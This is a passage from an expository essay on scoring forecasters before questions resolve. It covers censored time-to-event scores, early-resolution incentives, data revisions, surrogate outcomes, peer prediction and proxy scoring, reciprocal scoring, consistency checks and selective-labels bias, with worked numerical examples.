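∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{event has happened by s})² ds,

which adds up the Brier scores for every date so far. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show that this kind of score still rewards honesty about the part of the curve before the cut-off. A version of it works for forecasters who name only a median time. No such score exists for the mean time, which depends on how late the latest events come, and data up to the cut-off contain no information about that. The proofs assume the same cut-off for every case, as in a seven-day flood forecast, so a site with questions of different ages should compare them at equal ages.

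If forecasters gave only a year-end probability, somebody has to guess the probabilities for other dates. Lehmann suggests assuming a constant risk over time. That may be reasonable for earthquakes, but it is a poor guess for a bill that parliament will vote on in November.

### Why early resolution rewards exaggeration

Early resolution can also change what forecasters have reason to report. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. If she wins the second game, the question "Will Alice win the match?" resolves at once; if she loses it, everyone waits for the third. Suppose the forecaster values a reward after the second game at 1 + r times the same reward after the third. With p for Alice's chance of winning the match and p₂ for her chance of winning it in the second game, the best report under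 the Brier score is

(p + rp₂) / (1 + rp₂).

With evenly matched players, p is 75% and p₂ is 50%. A forecaster with r = 10% should report 76%, and one who values early rewards twice as highly should report 83%. Ordinary impatience has a small effect in this example. For the question "Will Bob win?" forecasters have an incentive to report too low a probability, because the question can resolve early only if Bob loses. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in tournament data that real forecasters respond to these incentives, and they conclude that existing forecasts probably overstate the chance that such events happen early. A site can make honest reporting optimal again by paying out only at the deadline, so that every outcome is discounted equally, but this doesn't work for events without a deadline.

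A badly chosen formula can do far more harm than impatience. Some platforms average a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question was open. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* gives the example of a question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving No after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the entire score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The best forecast for those two weeks solves

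0.1(1 − q) = 0.9 × (2/52) × q,

which gives q = 74%, for an event with a true chance of 10%.

### Figures that change after publication

Official statistics have the opposite problem, since the figure comes early but then changes. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes the value that the statistical agency publishes first from the value in force a fixed time later, 180 days by default. Forecasters often confuse these two targets, and Ahmed treats neither as the final truth.

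The choice of release can reverse a ranking. Take the question of whether British growth will exceed 0.6%, and suppose that first estimates tend to come in low. Gina and Hal both expect a first estimate of 0.6% and a figure of 0.8% after 180 days, each with a normally distributed error of 0.2 points. Hal thinks the question is about the first release and says 50%. Gina thinks it is about the later figure and says 84%. Their expected Brier scores are:

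| Forecaster | Label from the first release | Label from the later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hal (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gina (84%) | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The two forecasters agree entirely about the economy, yet each beats the other on one of the labels. Their ranking reverses because the revision is predictable. If first estimates were an unbiased proxy for later ones, squared error on the growth rate itself would rank forecasters correctly on either release.

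A question should therefore name the release that settles it, as the British growth question does. Users who care about actual growth would probably prefer the later figure, but they have to wait another six months for it. A site can also score provisionally on the first release and rescore on the later one. In the meantime, it can estimate the error rates e1 and e0 from past quarters, for which both figures exist, although these rates vary with how close growth is to the threshold.

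The worst choice is the figure now on the agency's website. Figures for old quarters have been revised for years and recent ones hardly at all, so forecasters with older records are judged against a different target from newcomers. Ahmed's rule avoids this by taking every figure at the same fixed age. If a quarter has not reached that age, its label is missing, and the latest available value is not a substitute.

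Revisions can also distort a comparison by changing the data that forecasters start from. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that a model built on revised data may look better than it could have been at the time. Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ERA, an AI system that writes forecasting software, had beaten the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season. ERA's average weighted interval score, a penalty that rises when forecast ranges are too wide or miss the outcome, was 25.9 against 29.1, an 11% improvement. But ERA made its forecasts afterwards from corrected counts, while the CDC's forecasters had worked in real time from preliminary counts.

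Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the cases by how much the last available count later changed. Where it changed by 1% or less, the ratio of ERA's penalty to the CDC forecast's was 1.00. Where it changed by more than 25%, the ratio was 0.69. Nine of the 1,430 cases accounted for a fifth of the total difference. In those nine, the preliminary counts had made the CDC forecast badly wrong, and its average penalty was 189, compared with 88 for ERA.

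Bracher and Funk attribute almost all of the lead to the corrected data. The results for the groups in between are less clear, with ratios of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.90, so a small real advantage is hard to rule out. But the advantage disappears where the data barely changed, which is strong evidence against the headline figure, though not evidence that the system forecasts badly. A revised version competed in real time the following season and ranked first for all three diseases in the contest. The safest comparison requires everyone to submit forecasts before the outcome, and a retrospective comparison at least needs the data exactly as they stood on the day of the forecast.

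### When an early signal can replace the outcome

Many early signals measure something other than the final outcome but are used to predict it. A streaming service uses a subscriber's viewing in the first week to predict whether they will stay for a year. Other examples are a paper's early citations and the crowd's current forecast on an open question. Statisticians call such a signal a surrogate outcome.

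A surrogate can replace the final outcome if, once we know the early signal, the outcome does not depend further on who or what we are judging:

P(outcome | early signal, judge) = P(outcome | early signal).

In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) trace this condition to Prentice's 1989 work on judging treatments in medical trials. They also describe the surrogate index, a popular method that Athey and colleagues proposed in 2019. It uses old cases to estimate how several early signals together predict the final outcome, then gives each new case its predicted outcome as a provisional label. Those who use it hope that a larger set of signals will capture everything that matters.

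The condition can fail, as in this example. Erin and Frank pick scientific findings for a digest. It takes five years to learn whether a finding holds up, but after a month the only available signal is whether other outlets covered it. In the past, 80% of covered findings held up, as did 30% of the rest. Other outlets cover 60% of Erin's picks and 50% of Frank's, so the index predicts that 60% of hers and 55% of his will hold up. But Erin favors famous laboratories, which get coverage even for weak results, and only 60% of her covered picks hold up. Her true rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 48%. Frank's picks follow the usual pattern, so his true rate is 55%. He is the better judge, but the index ranks him second.

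To find the mistake, the digest would need some old picks with known outcomes, to check whether Erin's findings that received coverage held up as often as other people's. A longer record of coverage would not reveal it.

Bibaut and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which the condition doesn't hold even though the treatment affects the outcome only through the early signal. Suppose a streaming service tests a new feature that increases viewing. People with more free time also watch more, and they are more likely to keep their subscriptions anyway. If two subscribers watch the same amount, one because of the feature and the other because of free time, the second is more likely to stay. The outcome therefore depends on the feature even among people with the same early signal, and an index built on ordinary viewing data will overestimate the feature's effect on subscriptions.

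An early signal can even improve while the late outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose a feature adds an hour of weekly viewing for each of 1,000 subscribers who would never leave. It also takes away 12 minutes for each of 1,000 wavering subscribers, and 20 of them cancel as a result. Average weekly viewing rises by 24 minutes, but the service loses subscribers.

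Bibaut and colleagues propose to learn the link between early viewing and retention from many past randomised experiments. Random assignment gives each group about the same amount of free time, so the method compares each experiment's effect on early viewing with its effect on retention. Because each experiment is small, chance differences between groups affect viewing and retention together and look like a real link. The method therefore splits each group and pairs the viewing of some members with the retention of others. The equivalent for reviewers or editors would be to assign cases to judges at random, which few journals do.

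### Many noisy signals

Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, start from a more modest assumption. No single signal satisfies the surrogate condition, but all of them are noisy measurements of something hidden that does, such as a customer's satisfaction. If the hidden quantity varies with variance σ_S² and each of k signals adds independent noise with variance σ_E², a regression on all of them recovers the fraction

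kσ_S² / (kσ_S² + σ_E²)

of the true long-term effect. With equal variances this is 50% for one signal, 83% for five and 97% for thirty. The bias shrinks as signals accumulate because their errors average out.

People often keep only the signals most correlated with the outcome. This loses most of the averaging across signals, and when there are many candidates, the correlations of those selected are likely to be partly due to chance. In simulations, Lal and colleagues tested a similar method that kept the ten signals with the largest regression coefficients. They compared it with methods such as ridge regression, which uses every signal but shrinks all the weights towards zero. With one hidden quantity, the methods performed about equally well. With five, selection did worst and became less accurate as more signals became available, while ridge regression was nearly as accurate as observing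 the outcome directly.

They also tested the methods on a randomised trial of a job-assistance programme in California, with nine years of records. They used earlier data to estimate the programme's effect on employment in the final year. The ridge estimate was closer to the measured effect when it used 32 quarters of employment data instead of 16, and closer still when earnings and welfare payments were added. The additional measures did not improve the estimate from ordinary regression. These results come from one programme, but they agree with the theory.

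More signals help only if they bring new information. If all the signals share an error, for example because they all react to the same news story, averaging doesn't remove it. A shared error with a quarter of the variance of the hidden quantity limits the recovered fraction to 80%. The bias can also be uneven. When several hidden qualities matter, the regression shrinks the poorly measured ones most, so a judge who is strong in those gets too little credit.

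### Learning while outcomes are pending

A system keeps making decisions while it waits for final outcomes. In *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019) calculated how much an early signal can help. Their example is an online bookshop that wants to recommend books customers will finish within 90 days.

The shop makes one prediction per round. Its regret is its total penalty minus the total penalty of the best fixed rule, chosen with full knowledge of the probabilities. The delay, D, is the number of predictions the shop makes before an outcome arrives, and N is the number of different books. If the shop learns about each book only from final outcomes, regret can grow in proportion to D × N. This is because each new book may become popular immediately, so that the shop makes D predictions about it before learning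 anything, and this can happen with all N books.

Now suppose the shop can see after a day whether a customer has read a third of the book. The factorisation assumption is that the book affects the final outcome only through this early observation:

P(finish | book) = Σ P(finish | early reading) × P(early reading | book),

where the sum runs over the possible early observations. This is the surrogate condition again, with books in place of judges. The shop can learn the second factor quickly for every new book. It learns the first factor slowly, but only once for all books. If 60% of customers who read a third on the first day finish, and 10% of the others do, a new book that half its buyers start that eagerly gets a prediction of 35% after one day.

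Mann and colleagues prove that regret then grows with D + N, apart from logarithms and factors for the number of possible signals and outcomes. With D = 1,000 and N = 500, this reduces the term from D × N = 500,000 to D + N = 1,500. This improvement applies when books can arrive in the worst possible order. If customers' choices come from a fixed distribution, predictions about any one book are spread out, and regret grows with D + N even without an early signal.

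The experiments replayed real data in sequences the researchers designed. In one, the task was to predict whether a software project on GitHub would receive at least three updates in the next three weeks, with the first week's updates as the early signal. Partway through, the sequence switched from quiet projects to busy ones. Methods using the early signal recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than a method that waited for final outcomes. The assumption did not hold exactly, because the same number of first-week updates predicted different final outcomes for quiet and busy projects. A variant that also learned a correction for each project from the final outcomes had the lowest losses.

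A second experiment tested predictions of whether buyers would still be using an item after seven days, based on their behaviour in the first two. The early signal helped greatly when new items kept appearing. When the selection changed slowly, the simple two-step method did worse than waiting, and the variant with corrections did about as well as waiting. An early signal therefore helps most with new items, and a system should let final outcomes override it when they arrive.

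### Updating on partial outcomes

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that does this for podcast recommendations at Spotify. The target is the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. In a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, the system learns only about the options it tries.

1. From old shows with complete records, estimate the average listening on each of the 60 days, how the daily averages vary together from show to show, and how listeners of the same show differ.
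2. Give each new show a starting belief based on those estimates. The belief is a normal distribution over 60 numbers, one for the show's average listening on each day.
3. For each user, draw one random set of 60 numbers from the current belief about every show, add them up, and recommend the show with the highest total. A show with an uncertain future sometimes draws a high total, so it gets tried.
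4. Each day, add whatever listening data have arrived and update the beliefs. A listener who discovered a show ten days ago contributes ten of the 60 numbers.
5. Repeat from step 3 with the updated beliefs.

Step 4 relies on correlations. If shows with strong second weeks usually have strong second months, strong second-week results raise the estimate for the second month and reduce its uncertainty, though not to zero.

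In a two-period example, early and late listening are each measured in standard deviations above the average show, and their correlation across shows is 0.8. Each listener's early measurement has noise with a variance of 100. If 100 listeners average 1 on the early measure, the noise in that average has a variance of 100/100 = 1. The expected late value is 0.8 × 1/(1 + 1) = 0.4, and the variance of the belief about the late value falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8²/(1 + 1) = 0.68. With 10,000 listeners and the same average, the expected value is 0.79 and the variance is 0.37. No number of early observations can push the variance below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, because early listening doesn't fully determine late listening.

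When the late figures arrive, the algorithm must not count the same enthusiasm twice, since a listener who plays everything will have high figures in both periods. If a listener's early and late personal deviations have a correlation of 0.8, the new information is the late figure minus 0.8 times the early one. The full algorithm does the same for all 60 days, subtracting from each day's figure what the listener's earlier days predict about their personal deviation. It doesn't need data from later days, so it can process each figure on arrival.

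Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret, the average amount by which recommendations fall short of the best show. Early data multiply this limit and the remaining standard deviation by the same factor. In the example above, the factor is √0.68, or 0.82, with 100 listeners per show and about 0.60 with 10,000. If early and late listening were unrelated, the factor would be 1 and the algorithm would do no better than one that waits.

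In simulations with real listening records for 200 shows, the algorithm had slightly more regret than a hypothetical one that received all 60 days of data immediately. An algorithm that rated shows by whether people returned on the second day kept making serious mistakes however long it ran. When the researchers replaced the starting belief from step 1 with an uninformative one, the advantage over waiting 60 days largely disappeared. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about how early and late listening had been related in the past.

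Spotify then ran a two-month randomised test involving hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked podcasts by the chance that a user would try a show multiplied by the number of days they would then listen. The old version estimated listening days only from listeners who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave new shows a default value. The new version used partial records. For recently released shows, it increased listening days per displayed recommendation by more than 50% and the rate at which users tried the shows by nearly 30%. Across all shows, listening days rose by 7%, while slightly fewer users tried something new.

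The test evaluated the updating in step 4 but not the random draws in step 3, because both versions ranked shows only by their current estimates. It is still strong evidence that partial outcomes can be worth using. A forecasting site could update its starting beliefs about newcomers in the same way as partial records come in. It would need enough complete records to learn how early results relate to later ones, and the newcomers would have to resemble the people in those records.

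## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Other forecasters' predictions give a forecasting site one early signal for every open question. Paleka and colleagues call waiting for questions to resolve the gold standard for evaluating forecasters. But a ForecastBench question about whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 may not resolve until then, and some questions never resolve, such as how many people would have died under a pandemic policy that no government adopted. In both cases, a site can still compare forecasts with one another.

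### The crowd's latest forecast as a provisional label

The first version of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provisionally scored forecasts on open questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites against the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. The penalty was the squared difference between the two forecasts. It was updated nightly as the crowd forecast changed, and the ordinary Brier score replaced it when the question resolved.

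Karger and colleagues argued that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. Later data support this. Dominus compared two market prices, ten days apart, for each of 3,175 questions that have since resolved. The average Brier score improved from 0.0843 for the earlier prices to 0.0767 for the later ones.

To see why the method can work, let f be the forecast and q the later crowd forecast. Suppose q is the correct probability given everything known by then, including f. By the same algebra that showed why hedging does not pay, the expected Brier score of f is

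(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the same for everyone who answered the question. Two forecasters' provisional penalties therefore differ by exactly as much as their expected final scores, so the ranking is unchanged. The provisional scores also contain less luck, because they don't depend on whether the question resolves Yes or No.

The missing term matters when forecasters have answered different questions. A forecaster who correctly says 60% has a provisional penalty of 0 while the question is open, but an expected penalty of 0.24 once it resolves. A site that averages the two kinds of score will therefore favor forecasters with more open questions. Karger and colleagues required every AI model to answer all the questions in a round, which kept comparisons within the round fair.

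The assumption about q is strong, and even a well-calibrated crowd can violate it. Suppose a takeover bid has a 90% chance of success if a certain shareholder supports it and a 30% chance otherwise. Both cases are equally likely, and only Ines knows which holds. The crowd forecasts 60%, and Joel copies it. Bids like this do succeed 60% of the time.

| Forecaster | Provisional penalty | Expected Brier score |
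|---|---|---|
| Ines (90% or 30%) | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Joel (always 60%) | 0 | 0.24 |

Ines is the much better forecaster, but she ranks second until the crowd's forecast has moved more than halfway from 60% to hers. Scoring against a later crowd forecast helps if her information has spread by then.

A biased crowd causes the same problem even when no forecaster has private information. If an event has an 80% chance of happening and the crowd says 65%, a forecaster who says 80% gets a provisional penalty of 0.0225. A forecaster who says 60% gets a penalty of only 0.0025, although her expected Brier score is worse (0.20 rather than 0.16).

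How often this matters depends on how good the forecasters are compared with the crowd. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. The price is probably a decent label for ranking most of these entries. It is least suitable for the few that may be more accurate than the market, such as the superforecasters' median forecast, which had a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100 on 57 resolved questions.

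Scoring against the crowd also makes copying look like skill. A forecaster who copies the market price receives no penalty while the question is open and the price has not moved. When Bastani and colleagues included market forecasts in the prompts they gave AI models, GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market figure on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts correlated with the market's at 0.994.

ForecastBench now appears to score market questions only after they resolve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the institute starts resolving forecasts after 14 days and adds a new system to the main leaderboard after 50. In August 2026 Dominus recomputed the superforecasters' market score from their 57 resolved questions alone and got 75.58 on the 0-to-100 Brier Index. The published figure was 75.6, so the open questions appear to have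 had no effect on it. The formula still includes the market price, but uses it to measure a question's difficulty. A forecaster who submitted the market price from the day forecasts were due would score exactly the same as the market.

### Building a proxy from the forecasts

Many sites have no market price to score forecasts against, so they have to build a proxy from their own forecasts. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) shows that scoring forecasters by their squared distance from a proxy is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the event's true probability, whatever that probability is. The proxy need not be right on any single question. The same condition made squared error safe for noisy measurements of volatility.

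The plain average of the forecasts usually fails this test because it is too close to 50%. Witkowski and colleagues explain why with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. Two people each flip it once in private and then forecast the chance of heads on the next flip. Someone who saw heads should forecast 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If both saw heads, both forecast 68%, so the average is also 68%. But two heads are stronger evidence than one, so the correct forecast from both flips is 13/17, or about 76%.

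Their remedy is the extremised mean, which pushes the average m away from 50%:

m^α / (m^α + (1 − m)^α).

With α = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The right value of α depends on how much information the forecasters share. It is about 1.56 in the coin example, but it would be 1 if both people had watched the same flip, because their agreement would add no information.

Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on data from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that supplied geopolitical forecasts to the US intelligence community. They used 98 questions and 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they repeatedly drew two separate sets of 30 questions. They picked the better forecaster by proxy score, with α = 2, on one set and by actual outcomes on the other.

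Thirty outcomes are too few to settle which of two forecasters is better, so the researchers also measured how reliable the outcomes were. The same forecaster scored higher on two sets of 30 outcomes 71% of the time. If the better forecaster scores higher on each set with probability c, the two sets agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², which gives c = 0.82. Proxy scores agreed with the outcomes 65% of the time, and the same reasoning gives a 73% chance that the better forecaster has the higher proxy score.

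With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcomes, presumably because they contain less luck. With more questions, their accuracy rose more slowly and seemed to level off below that of outcomes, which suggests that some bias remained. A result of 73% is still useful for a score that needs no outcomes, but the exact percentages may not carry over to other sites, because the 210 pairs share 98 questions and come from the most active participants.

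A site's operators may also want to know which forecasters to trust on questions that are still open. In 71% of cases, proxy scores on 30 open questions correctly predicted who would do better on those questions. Real scores from 30 other questions that had already resolved were equally accurate.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Proxy scoring needs an unbiased proxy. Liu and colleagues accept a biased one and estimate its error rates instead. Their method applies the surrogate correction to labels from other participants:

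1. For each forecast, choose a random peer who answered the same question, and turn the peer's probability into a label by a weighted draw. A forecast of 70% becomes Yes seven times out of ten.
2. Estimate how often such labels are wrong.
3. Score the forecast against the label, corrected for those error rates.

The second step looks impossible without outcomes, but the pattern of agreement among peers contains the answer. Let p be the share of questions whose true answer is Yes, and take labels from three peers on every question. As before, e1 is the chance that a true Yes gets the label No, and e0 the chance that a true No gets the label Yes. If peers make their mistakes independently,

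P(one given label is Yes) = p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0,
P(two are both Yes) = p(1 − e1)² + (1 − p)e0²,
P(all three are Yes) = p(1 − e1)³ + (1 − p)e0³.

The site can count all three frequencies on the left, which leaves three equations in three unknowns. Suppose the frequencies are 44%, 28% and 20.96%. One solution is that 40% of the answers are Yes and the labels are wrong 20% of the time, for Yes and No answers alike. The only other solution is that 60% of the answers are Yes and the labels are wrong 80% of the time, again for both. To choose between them, the site has to know whether more or fewer than half of the answers are Yes.

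The method assumes that questions are independent and similar enough that a single pair of error rates applies to all of them, and that each participant uses the same strategy on every question. It also assumes that participants' information is independent given the true outcome. Under these assumptions, with enough questions and participants, honest reporting is the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as their reports contain some information.

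Liu and colleagues tested this on 14 datasets: four from the Good Judgment Project, three from a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence research agency, and seven from MIT with questions on topics such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. They compared each person's surrogate score with the score based on the true answers. For the Brier and log scores, the correlation exceeded 0.8 on nine datasets. It exceeded 0.8 on at most six with proxy scoring, and on at most two with three methods that reward correlation between participants' answers. The surrogate scores therefore ranked people fairly well, despite the 20% shortfall in penalties.

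Researchers call all these methods peer prediction. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) tested whether these methods could improve a crowd's forecast. On the same 14 datasets, they ranked participants by each of the five peer-based scores and averaged only the forecasts of the top tenth, or of the top ten people if that was more. The average Brier score, on the usual 0-to-1 scale, fell from 0.145 for the whole crowd to between 0.111 and 0.115. The choice of peer score made no significant difference.

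All five scores agreed on about half of the people in the top 30%, and about 60% of those people really belonged there. Choosing at random would have got 30% right. This accuracy is good enough for improving an average, in which individual mistakes partly cancel, but much less suitable for deciding one person's pay or reputation.

In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) used simulations and real data on students grading one another to study whether the reward each person actually receives reflects the quality of that person's work. Most existing peer prediction methods did little better than simple baselines. The methods that measured quality best were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Adding a realistic statistical model of how graders behave improved some methods in both respects.

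The amount of data probably explains part of the contrast. Participants in the forecasting datasets answered between 28 and 90 questions each on average, and each question had from 18 to 1,301 answers. Students typically grade three to six pieces of work per assignment, and a course has about ten assignments. Peer reviewers are much closer to the students than to the forecasters in how much data they provide.

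### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring rewards participants more when their forecasts are closer to those of another group. Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for questions whose answers nobody can check. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes and criticises their two experiments.

The first study randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three payment schemes. The first scheme did not reward accuracy, the second used a proper score against the true outcomes, and the third, reciprocal scoring, rewarded participants for predicting what a team of superforecasters had said. Each person worked on ten forecasting tasks. The second and third schemes both produced significantly more accurate forecasts than the first. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were slightly less accurate than those under proper scoring,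 but the difference was not significant. People in these two groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

In *Better scoring rules*, Sempere objects that the method resembles a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges win by choosing the face that other judges will choose. Forecasters have a reason to predict the future mainstream opinion, which may differ from what will happen. Sempere proposes two replacement rules.

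The coin example shows when this objection holds. Suppose everyone in a large reference group flips the coin once and honestly reports 68% or 32%. The group's median is then 68% if the coin favours heads and 32% if it favours tails. A forecaster outside the group sees heads, so she thinks there is an 80% chance that the coin favours heads. If her penalty is the squared distance from the median, her best report is

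0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 32% = 61%,

although she believes 68%. If the reference group faces the same incentive and also shades its reports to 61%, her best report falls to 56%, then to 54%, and eventually to 50%. At that point nobody's forecast contains any information.

Now suppose the reference group tries to be right. It pools its flips, works out which way the coin leans, and reports 80% or 20%. Her best report is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, which is what she believes. Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards honesty if the reference group tries to be right and knows everything relevant that the forecaster knows. The market forecast had to meet the same condition. That condition would fail for Ines, because nobody else had her information about the shareholder.

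This is the best answer to Sempere, but it defends only some versions of the method. Lehmann points out that the experiment's target was a separate team of superforecasters, which ordinary participants could reasonably assume was closer to the truth than they were. The original idea was for comparable groups to predict each other, and the experiment provides little evidence about that. Skilled forecasters might also be better at colluding, or might hold back information that they expect the other group to lack.

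The second experiment did use experienced forecasters. Two teams predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and their answers were fairly similar. This shows that the procedure is practical, but we can't tell whether the estimates were accurate because nobody can observe the true effects.

### Checking forecasts against logic

A site can also compare a forecaster's answers with one another. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. An event cannot be more likely by June than by December of the same year, and two events together cannot be more likely than either alone. These checks need no outcomes or other forecasters, so a site can run them on a language model's forecasts immediately.

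The original ForecastBench contained questions that allow a model's forecasts to be scored against each other. Half of the 1,000 questions for AI models paired two ordinary questions, such as whether the American stock market would reach a record high and whether the country would enter a recession. Models gave a probability for each of the four combinations and also answered the two questions separately. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, and the probabilities of "record and recession" and "record and no recession" should add up to the model's separate forecast for a record.

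For the simplest check, the link with accuracy is exact. Suppose a forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite. Let s = a + b − 1 be the inconsistency, let m = (a + 1 − b)/2 be the consistent forecast halfway between the two answers, and let x be the outcome. The average Brier score on the two questions is

(m − x)² + s²/4.

Someone who says 60% to both questions has s = 0.2 and m = 50%, so her average score is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. Answering 50% to both would have lowered her average score by 0.01 whatever happened. The check reveals this avoidable loss, the second term, but gives no information about the first.

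The first term is usually far larger. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecaster who gives it 90% and its opposite 10% is consistent and has an expected score of 0.73. One who gives them 20% and 90% is inconsistent, but her expected score is better, at 0.095. A forecaster passes every logical check if her answers all come from one coherent picture of the world, even a badly mistaken one.

Consistency may still correlate with accuracy across language models, because a weak model could easily be bad at both. The correlation would weaken once developers optimized for the consistency check. A model can make two answers add up to 100% by forecasting the first and subtracting it from 100%, which adds no information about the event. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence of skill, although failing it is good evidence of a flaw.

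### Mistakes that the whole group shares

The logic behind the three-peer equations goes back to the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which estimates both the true answers and each judge's reliability from the judges' answers alone. A common fitting method starts with the majority answer to each question and estimates every judge's error rates against those answers. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable judges, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The model assumes that, for any given true answer, judges make their mistakes independently of one another.

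Suppose instead that most forecasters rely on the same news source, which is right 70% of the time. Each of them repeats its answer 90% of the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise, independently of the others. Their true accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. But their answers agree with one another exactly as they would if the news source were always right and each forecaster were 90% accurate, so the model estimates their accuracy at 90%.

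Another forecaster does her own research and is right 80% of the time, independently of the news source. She agrees with it on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of questions, so the model rates her at 62%, the lowest rating in the group, even though she is the best forecaster. Adding more forecasters who follow the same source would only strengthen the false consensus.

The MIT datasets suggest this is a practical problem. One of the methods Wang and colleagues tested, like Dawid–Skene, treats the true answers as hidden and infers them from everyone's forecasts. It was almost perfect on two datasets, with Brier scores of 0.02 and 0.00. On four others it scored between 0.30 and 0.42, worse than answering 50% to everything. Wang and colleagues think its accuracy depends heavily on how well the data fit its assumptions. Shared misconceptions are one reason the data might not fit, but the results don't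 show how much of the failure they caused.

Selecting the best people by peer score was safer, but it could still do worse than averaging everyone. On one MIT dataset, where the majority was right on 62% of questions, the average of the selected forecasters scored between 0.26 and 0.27, compared with 0.24 for the plain average of everyone.

One possible remedy is to ask people what they expect others to say. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania may also know that many people would choose Philadelphia. Minimal pivoting doubles the average forecast and subtracts the average prediction of other people's forecasts. If people give Philadelphia 60% on average but expect others to give it 70%, the result is 50%. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, minimal pivoting was clearly more accurate than the average forecast on three MIT datasets, about equal on one and less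 accurate on three. It can help only if people who know the answer also know that others are mistaken.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 peer-based payment methods and found limited and generally weak experimental evidence that they make people more truthful. Many have proofs that honesty pays if everyone else is honest, but most are too complicated to explain to participants, which makes them hard to test and use. In one study of Australian films, participants earned more if their forecasts of box-office takings were close to the median forecast. Their forecasts beat random guessing but were much less accurate than the same people's answers to other questions, which were scored against the truth. Those other questions may simply have been easier.

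Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet rely on these methods in science, policy or business, and that they are the wrong choice wherever someone can check the answer. A proper score rewards honesty as long as there is some chance of a check, so people who forecast the results of repeating ten studies have a reason to be truthful about all ten, even if only one might ever be repeated.

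## Which cases get checked, and how audits correct for it

A proper scoring rule can give people a reason to answer honestly even if only a few of their answers are checked, provided they can't tell in advance which ones. But a judge's own decisions often determine which cases get checked, and ranking judges on those cases alone can put a poor judge above a good one.

Suppose two moderators, Kira and Leon, each see 1,000 posts on a social network, and 100 posts in each batch are false. The site sends every post they flag to a fact-checker and does not check the rest.

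| | Kira | Leon |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 40 | 110 |
| Flagged posts that are false | 38 | 88 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 80% |
| False posts missed | 62 | 12 |
| Share of false posts caught | 38% | 88% |

The site has data for only the first three rows, so it ranks Kira higher. Over all 1,000 posts, Leon is right 96.6% of the time and Kira 93.6%.

### Labels that depend on the decision

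*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines decisions that determine which outcomes can be observed. In its bail example, a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would return for trial. Similarly, a journal seldom learns whether the papers it rejected were right, and many notes on social networks never receive a verdict.

Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded facts about a case, and D = 1 a decision that leads to a check. The goal is to estimate P(Y | X), but the site's data show only P(Y | X, D = 1), as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out.

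Doctors call the same problem verification bias. Patients who test positive are much more likely to have the biopsy that settles the diagnosis. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, if the choice of whom to check depends only on the test result, the checked patients give an unbiased estimate of the share of positive results that are correct, but a biased estimate of the share of sick patients the test detects. The 95% and 80% are therefore accurate, but they don't measure how many false posts the moderators missed. If the site used only checked posts to calculate the share of false posts each moderator caught, both would get 100%, because the only false posts it knows about are ones they flagged.

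A system that learns from its own decisions can make the problem permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one type of case, and all the accepted cases turn out well. Retraining on those cases never produces evidence about the other type. Similarly, a site that consulted fact-checkers only about flags from trusted moderators would never find out that a distrusted moderator had improved.

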